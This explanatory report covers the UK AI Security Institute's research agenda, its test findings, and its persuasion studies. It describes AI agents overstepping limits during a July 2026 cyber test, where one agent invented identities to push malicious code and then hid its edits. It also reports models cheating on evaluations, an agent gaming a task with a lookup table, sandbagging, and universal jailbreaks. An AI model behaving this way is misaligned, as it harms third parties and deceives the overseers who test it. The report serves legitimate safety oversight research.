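# The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda

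## Where did the agenda come from, and what does it say?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Much of its work is pre-deployment testing, in which outside experts examine a model before its developer releases it. According to its *About* page, the Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes the staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The Institute is not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that its access to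 them has come under threat.

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025. It covers six kinds of risk to study, two programmes for measuring AI systems better, and three lines of work on protections. The Institute called the document a snapshot and warned that the work was too sensitive to publish in full. Most of the agenda grew out of two years of earlier plans, and the government changed the Institute's name during that time.

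### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a team of AI experts, initially called the Foundation Model Taskforce. That September, ministers told Parliament that they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) that the department employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. He wanted neutral testers so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework".

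Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presents it as a permanent version of the government's AI taskforce, but the Institute inherited only the taskforce's work on risks. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the department would keep the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and building up Britain's own AI capability.

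Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The department named four priorities for testing:

- "dual-use capabilities", such as help with cybercrime or weapons;
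- effects on society, including manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of safeguards, the technical measures that stop people from misusing an AI system;
- loss of control, in which AI systems take harmful action that people cannot oversee or stop.

Officials also wrote that both safety and security were in scope, a line that matters for the later quarrel over the name.

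Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that testing of unreleased models had begun by February 2024. Days later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) explained its methods. Automated question sets give a quick, shallow measure of what a model knows. In red-teaming, experts attack the model to find its weaknesses. Uplift studies measure how much better a person does a task with AI than with the internet alone. A fourth kind of test covers agents, which plan and use tools such as web browsers with little supervision.

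The same document describes the Institute's own experiments on bias. Staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to act as a friend and recommend careers. When told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, that figure fell to 13%, and "historian" rose from 4% to 74%. The Institute also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models drew better pictures but still produced stereotypes. Bias was a small part of the Institute's work in early 2024, and the focus was already shifting. Staff wrote that their next studies of society would concentrate on psychological and "epistemic" effects, meaning AI's effects on people's minds and beliefs.

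The Institute's first test results, published that May, covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*. They did not cover effects on society. The Institute and its American counterpart then jointly tested two models before deployment, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, according to *Updates on AISI's work*.

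By its first anniversary the Institute had evaluated 16 models. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung said that these tests did not certify a model as safe and that much of the output was too sensitive to release. They also welcomed a government plan to put the Institute on a statutory footing, which they thought would give it the power and independence it needed. Two years later, when its directors de Zoete and Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the Institute was still part of the department.

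### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The timing invited suspicion because Britain had joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. MacKenzie notes in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that JD Vance, the American vice-president, criticised AI safety efforts at the summit.

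In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle gave other reasons for the new name: it matched what most people would expect such a body to do, and businesses will only use AI they can trust. He also called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress" in a statement to Axios (*UK renames AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, sets out the practical changes. The Institute would gain a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The Institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Of these two subjects, only bias had ever been among its four testing priorities.

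Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle might now go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

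Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the taskforce's cybersecurity partnership in 2023, was now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), she raised a different worry, that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would let AI systems into military use. She argued that proper evaluation had to be kept separate from partnerships with industry. The government had used the same press release to announce an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the Institute tests.

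Criticism also came from people who wanted less attention to risk. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, thought the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. It considered the new name almost meaningless because the Institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks.

Ministers agreed with that last point. Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) repeated that the name reflected the team's long-standing priorities. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that his department was handling bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a fund for technical and social remedies. This leaves Birtwistle without an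 answer on who would test frontier models for bias before release.

The ministers were roughly right about where the Institute's effort had been going, but wrong to suggest that nothing had changed. The founding paper lists bias, the Institute ran experiments on it, and Sunak had promised in 2023 that the Institute would examine social harms "like bias and misinformation". Adam Beaumont, who directed the Institute in 2025, was more candid that December, writing in its review of the year that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

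### What the Institute planned

A second shift drew much less notice. On 11 March 2025, Institute staff warned in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that AI systems were gaining abilities faster than anyone was developing protections. After a year spent building tests, the Institute would expand its own research on protections and pay outsiders to do more. The second half of the agenda closely follows this post, with the same three teams and some passages repeated word for word.

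The agenda has two parts, one on risks and one on solutions. Three of the six risk domains concern people misusing AI. "Cyber misuse" covers help with hacking. "Dual-use science" is the Institute's name for its chemical and biological work, since the same scientific ability can serve both beneficial research and weapons-making. "Criminal misuse" covers other crime. A fourth domain, "autonomous systems", covers loss of control. "Human influence" covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives its users, and "societal resilience" covers the effects of AI spreading through the economy, including overreliance, job losses and markets disrupted by interacting AI agents.

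Two measurement programmes serve all six. The science of evaluations team checks whether tests, including the Institute's own, support the conclusions people draw from them. The post-training team tries to bring out everything a model can do, using better prompts, extra tools or further training, because a model that underperforms in a test looks safer than it is.

On the solutions side, the safeguard analysis team attacks developers' protections and looks for ways to improve them. The attacks it looks for include universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The control team assumes that a model might work against its operators and studies how monitoring and restrictions could still prevent disaster. The alignment team aims for AI systems that do not try to cause harm.

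Several teams use safety cases, which come from older safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. The teams mostly write "sketches", incomplete versions that expose gaps. If a safety argument rests on an untested claim, that claim becomes a candidate for the next experiment.

Set beside the founding paper, the agenda shows more continuity than the row over the name would suggest.

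| Priority in November 2023 | Where it went in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts | Human influence, societal resilience; nothing on bias or discrimination |
| System safety and security | Safeguard analysis |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, control, alignment |
| Better evaluation methods (a research project, not a testing priority) | Science of evaluations, capabilities post-training |

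The Institute labelled societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025", though its 2024 testing plan already included studying what people use AI for at home and at work. The 2025 agenda expanded this work to track adoption across whole sectors, using interviews and field observation alongside quantitative data, and then to develop remedies.

The Institute said it considered three things when choosing risks: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI particularly worsens it, and whether a government research body is best placed to solve it. Chemical and biological weapons easily meet these criteria, if only because testing for them requires secret knowledge. Other work fits less well. To test whether models comply with criminal requests, staff wrote a large set of questions and had another model grade each answer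 as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Their published example asks how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. Models should refuse to help with that, but it falls some way short of a threat to national security, and the Institute did not explain how it weighs the criteria against one another.

The institute planned to have an effect in three ways. Under "state awareness", it would brief British ministers, the US government and other allies. Under "international protocols", it would turn findings into shared standards. As an "independent technical partner to labs", it would test companies' models and help fix the problems it found. All three depend on others choosing to take its advice, and the third also depends on companies giving it access to their models. Khlaaf distrusted this reliance on companies for access.

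The agenda's largest omission is dual-use science. In a footnote to the list of domains, the Institute says it will not cover its work in this area. The agenda gives the domain a one-sentence definition, while every other domain has its own section with methods and future aims. Yet the government had put chemical and biological weapons first among its examples when it explained the Institute's new name. The secrecy is easy to defend, since a detailed account of which dangerous tasks the Institute tests could help people who want to do harm. But it also means that nobody outside the Institute can check this part of its work against a published plan.

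### Did the Institute give up on safety?

Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* said in February 2025 that the institute would turn from bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" to cybersecurity and crime. That November, after the agenda was published, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, similarly claimed that the British and American institutes "now focus only on security risks". It described AI security as the protection of AI models, systems and infrastructure.

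This is hard to reconcile with the agenda. Three of its eleven areas deal with AI systems that cause harm on their own, with no criminal or hostile state involved. The autonomous systems team planned to measure whether models tend to preserve themselves or subvert controls, and whether they "sandbag", deliberately doing badly in a test to hide what they can do. The control team wanted methods that would still work as AI approaches and passes human ability. The alignment team went furthest, writing that no one has a reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable system from getting round its safeguards. It aimed to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence", meaning from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. One of the team's main subjects is scalable oversight, the search for ways to judge AI behaviour that is too complex for people to judge unaided.

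In 2023 the department had treated loss of control mainly as something to measure. By 2025 the Institute had teams trying to prevent it, so this part of "safety" had grown. Politicians had not disowned it either. Kyle said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and a month later, in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, Hogarth still called alignment and human oversight "key open questions in technical AI safety". The critics' case is good on bias and discrimination but poor on everything else. The agenda gives no budget or headcount for the Institute's teams, so it is evidence of what the Institute intended to do but not of how much effort it would make.

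### A thin response

The agenda drew little reaction. techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, published a warm summary the same day, *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). It quoted Jade Leung, then the Institute's chief technology officer, who hoped the agenda would "galvanise other research bodies". Leung has been the Institute's vice-chair since September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Whittaker's *UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published*, from the law firm Burges Salmon, summarised the document largely in the agenda's own words and offered no opinion. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*, a short item in the public-sector trade press, added a quotation from Kyle.

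None of the three write-ups, by UKAuthority, techUK and Whittaker, asked whether the Institute had picked the right risks or told readers that the chemical and biological work was missing. UKAuthority left dual-use science off its list of research areas, techUK mentioned it as though it were like the rest, and Whittaker copied the asterisk beside it but not the footnote. The researchers and campaigners who had argued over the Institute's name in February said little publicly in May about its plans.

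## What has testing for dangerous misuse found, and do safeguards hold?

The agenda left out AISI's plans for chemical and biological testing, but AISI has since published some of the results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, pools two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems and covers chemistry, biology, hacking and the strength of developers' safeguards.

### Chemistry and biology

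The Institute first tests models on two private sets of written questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Each set has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology.

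In a harder test, models write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. AI graders mark each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and the Institute checked a selection of them in a laboratory. The Institute also tests troubleshooting by asking what to do about an experiment that has gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on these questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher. Models did worse at designing plasmids, which are rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the parts but often failed to assemble them correctly.

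These tests measure what a model knows, but the security concern is how much it helps someone with no training. In one uplift study, non-experts tried to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The chance of success rises by less than 4.7 times. If one person in ten succeeded with only the internet, for example, about one in three would succeed with the model.

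Being able to write a protocol doesn't mean being able to carry it out. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it reports no success rates or comparison group, and the most motivated participants may have both used the model more and been more likely to succeed anyway.

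*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a stronger test, a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

Both findings can be true, because someone can write a protocol that passes grading without being able to carry it out. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to recognise when something looks wrong. The troubleshooting questions describe the problem clearly for the model, whereas a novice in the laboratory has to notice and describe it themselves. A trial of 153 people can also miss a modest benefit. But the trial is stronger evidence than the question sets of what novices can do in a laboratory, because it measured this directly. It doesn't show how much AI helps trained scientists,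 and models have improved considerably since mid-2025.

Besides chatbots, people could misuse the specialised AI tools that biologists use, for example to design proteins. On 26 October 2026, the Institute published two studies of ways to prevent this.

Many biological AI models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter them, including by stripping out refusals and other filters. Some developers therefore remove dangerous material from the training data, in the hope that the model never learns it. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited this data filtering as a justification for releasing a model openly.

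Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training models on protein sequences with and without those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but left them about as good at everything else. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, and further training on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing time. This would also require the data and some skill, but an $80 cost is a poor barrier if filtering is the main reason for thinking a release is safe.

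Other developers keep a tool's code private and choose who may use it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions. Each agent got the training data, one graphics processor, 12 hours and either a paper's abstract or its full text, with no internet access. All four agents matched a closed-source molecular design tool on the chosen measure, even with the abstract alone. The best attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beat ProteinMPNN, a well-known protein design tool, by 12.5%. An attempt at either tool cost less than $20 on average.

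No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. Claude Opus 5 reached at most 60% of that tool's score, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better only by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures, which was not the task. The successes may also overstate the agents' ability, because Muthupandiyan and colleagues scored only one narrow function of each tool, and the agents may have remembered published code for the two open ones. They are less likely to have remembered code for the closed tool, but it was also the simplest. A developer worried about misuse could also withhold the training data, which these agents were given.

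### Hacking

The Institute grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which are meant for someone with under a year's experience. Two years later, the best models completed half. In 2025 the Institute also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

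A real attack chains many such tasks together, and the Institute's agenda included plans to test this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. As an agent moves through a range, it collects "flags", short pieces of text that prove it has completed each stage. In December 2025 the Institute published results for the first three of nine flags in one range. Models were increasingly able to get the easiest of the three but rarely got the other two, even though the Institute tested each flag separately.

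That limit did not last long. In spring 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better at multi-step attacks than earlier models, and soon after, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish. In May AISI reported that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months. Open-weight models were also catching up with closed ones. AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

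The Institute did the work it had planned on simulated networks, and the results changed faster than its December report suggested they would. The exact pace is less certain. AISI also found that letting agents use more computing power raises their scores and changes how fast the most capable models seem to be improving. On 21 July 2026, it reported finding models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

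### The July 2026 incident

A week later, on 28 July, the Institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the Institute had been comparing two cyber ranges by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

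In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The Institute found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

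No agent escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from other systems. The Institute had published a benchmark for such escapes in March, but the agents in July had no need to escape, because staff had given them open internet access to download tools. Staff had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to see everything the models could do. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. Those instructions explain only part of the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The Institute conceded that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

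The agent may have believed that its targets were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation to examine this possibility. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Believing the targets were simulated is therefore a weak excuse, and the investigators advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

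The Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October, as it explained in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing:

- staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be standard in cyber tests;
- new monitoring watches each test as it runs, and can flag or block actions outside the task;
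- staff check that a task has a legitimate solution, and design tests on the assumption that a model may overstep.

These precautions are sensible, but a more closed test may understate what a human attacker could do with a model. The Institute allowed internet access in the first place because an attacker would have it.

### Do safeguards hold?

The Institute's experts judge safeguards by how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak. They count an attack as successful if it reliably gets the model to answer forbidden questions about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025, they had succeeded against every system they had tested.

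The Institute's testers have also had to work harder to get past safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second system took more than seven hours and a new attack, and the Institute bases its figure of a 40-fold increase on this difference. The Institute attributes the increase to extra layers of protection added by several developers, such as safety training and separate models that monitor conversations as they happen.

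A comparison of two systems cannot establish a trend across the industry, and biological misuse is among the subjects developers defend best. The Institute found other subjects much easier to attack, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The Institute attributes the strength of safeguards to how much effort a company puts into them.

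In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard a less reliable measure of its strength. If software can do the searching, an attacker may need mainly computing power to get past a defence that would hold up a skilled person for a day.

More recently, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also worked on the tool-rebuilding study, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, while versions with full protection always refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests even without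 the filters. Outside testing clearly improved the model within three weeks. But refusal tests use plain requests, so they are much easier to pass than a determined search for a jailbreak.

Safeguards also change after release. SecureBio now regularly gives models the same 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A test at launch can therefore go out of date within weeks. The low starting figure also shows that strict safeguards turn away honest biologists.

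On this evidence, safeguards can only delay misuse. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer appears short for hacking, based on the Institute's own figures. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, and users can cheaply remove their protections, then even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would hold back a given ability for about half a year. The buffer may be longer for biology, because an attacker also needs laboratory skills, which Hong and colleagues' evidence suggests a chatbot does not readily provide.

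### Who decides what the Institute may test?

All this work depends on developers' consent. In September 2026 the American government interfered, according to a Politico report that Stan (2026) summarises in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until American officials had tested them. An unnamed official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the Institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it for now.

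On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the reports of the restriction and of its reversal.

The episode intensified an old argument over whether the Institute needs legal powers. In 2024 its leaders welcomed a plan to give it a statutory footing, and the Mythos 5.1 case shows why. The government's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI include commitments to work with the Institute, according to its review of 2025, but these did not get it access to the model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for The House magazine, asked whether the Institute was "still fit for purpose" as calls for regulation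 grew.

The Institute itself was not asking for powers over developers that autumn. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which it published the day after the Telegraph's report, says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to help industry develop better practices and standards. One practical reason for caution is that companies let the Institute test models with the filters switched off, and they might offer less to an inspector than to a partner. Demanding models without filters by law would also be awkward so soon after the July incident.

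Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing the voluntary arrangement would take legislation, but they focus on making the Institute less dependent on early access to models. They want it to support British companies that test AI, help set the requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done. Other countries' institutes already use Inspect, the Institute's free testing software. This work is useful, but British ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

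A law would solve only part of the problem. It could stop a company from deciding on its own to refuse the Institute, which matters if companies stop cooperating voluntarily. In September, though, the objection came from the US government, and a British law would have left Anthropic and OpenAI facing conflicting demands from the two governments. For models built in America, the Institute needs the US government's consent as well as the developers'.

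## How does the Institute study harm to people and society?

Much of the Institute's work on people and society does not require early access to models. Researchers can pay people to talk to a publicly available chatbot, or collect public data on what developers build. Two of the agenda's domains, human influence and societal resilience, rely mostly on these methods. A third, criminal misuse, also involves testing models before release.

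The AI Security Institute named three risks under the topic of human influence. The first is overt persuasion, deception and manipulation. The second is the one-sided emotional bond that people can form with a chatbot or virtual character, which leaves them open to manipulation. The third is imperceptible influence, in which a system steers what people think, feel or do for commercial or political ends. The Institute has published most about persuasion.

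### Persuasion

The main persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, was published in the journal *Science* in December 2025. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK chat with one of 19 language models. Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The model then argued for a position chosen in advance, over two to ten turns, and participants rated the statement again. The researchers compared the participants' ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

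The 707 statements covered British politics from healthcare to immigration and were balanced between left and right. The models ranged from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The researchers also varied how the models argued, instructing some to tell stories, for example, and others to appeal to moral values or to give facts and evidence.

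This design let the researchers compare several things that might make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report each gain in persuasion alongside the effect before that gain, both in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message written by it | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
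| A reward model that picks the replies, with open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A reward model that picks the replies, with commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The reward model is a second AI model that the researchers trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, and the participant sees only the one the reward model scores highest. With the reward model, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer's rules for its own chatbot can't stop someone who builds a persuasive chatbot this way.

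Personal information made little difference to how persuasive the models were, despite widespread fears that AI would tailor propaganda to each voter. A model's size mattered less than its training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which the researchers believe was the same size. That is a bigger gain than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among commercial models, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. AISI overstated the effect of size in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, where it wrote that persuasiveness rises with size in both open and commercial models.

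The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of its persuasiveness. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling a model to appeal to moral values or to use "deep canvassing", a technique human campaigners use in long personal conversations, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

The models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check nearly 467,000 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the researchers had told GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, or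 26.5 among people who disagreed at first, and that nearly 30% of the claims made this way would be inaccurate.

The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the Institute suggests that models that make many claims may run out of reliable facts.

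It is hard to tell from a survey experiment how many votes a campaign could win this way. The participants were paid, and nobody argued the other side. They could stop after two turns and stayed for nine minutes on average, but unpaid voters may not want to debate housing policy with a chatbot at all. The researchers consider this reluctance one of the main limits on AI persuasion. Still, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

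Because the models persuaded by volume, the researchers predicted that AI could beat even elite human persuaders. A team that included several of them tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which set AI against ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results.

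The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the unrestricted AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. With the limits, the number of claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is good evidence that volume explains much of the advantage. Limiting chatbots in this way is a possible safeguard, but people running propaganda campaigns would not choose to apply it to their own.

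The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The estimate for the canvassers is imprecise, which makes the threefold difference imprecise as well. Canvassers may also do better in person than by text.

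When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the persuasion had worn off. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation long before an election would therefore have little effect. Repeated conversations, or one just before polling day, could matter more, but neither study tested them. The studies also didn't test voice or video, although the agenda included plans to study persuasion by systems that use more than text.

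### Everyday use of chatbots

In September 2025, the Institute published a study of how people ordinarily use chatbots for politics, which mostly involves chatbots that have not been instructed to change their minds. It surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election.

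The Institute also ran randomised trials in which people researched political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both groups came to believe more true information and less misinformation, by almost the same amount. This is consistent with the persuasion study, since a model answering questions behaves differently from one instructed to win an argument. The Institute acknowledged that other studies had found chatbots to do more harm, and called the question open.

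The evidence on emotional bonds is weaker. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. To study dependence, the Institute examined posts in an online forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with virtual characters. During one outage, people posted more than 30 times as much as usual. Many described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, and some said they had been neglecting their responsibilities.

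These posts show that some people are distressed when they lose access to an AI companion, but not how common this is, because the forum attracts the keenest users and an outage prompts the unhappiest of them to post. Outages of other services, such as banking apps, also prompt complaints online. The Institute also mentions large randomised trials on emotional dependence, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results only from the survey and the forum. A trial that followed people over time would be better evidence of whether companions cause harm or attract people who were already lonely.

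Two publications from 2026 deal with how chatbots behave towards their users. *Ask Don't Tell*, which the AI Security Institute published in April, reports that the way people phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells users what they want to hear. It advises users to ask questions rather than make statements. This is one of the few remedies in the Institute's work on human influence, and users can apply it themselves, though people who want agreement are unlikely to use it. The work on sycophancy is the closest the Institute has come in print to the third risk, imperceptible influence, but a model can flatter people without anyone having designed it to sell them something or change their vote.

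In June the Institute released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It covers five languages, in text and speech, and draws on how real users ask the question. The Institute had found in an earlier survey that most people in the UK thought AI should disclose that it isn't human.

### Risks from wide use

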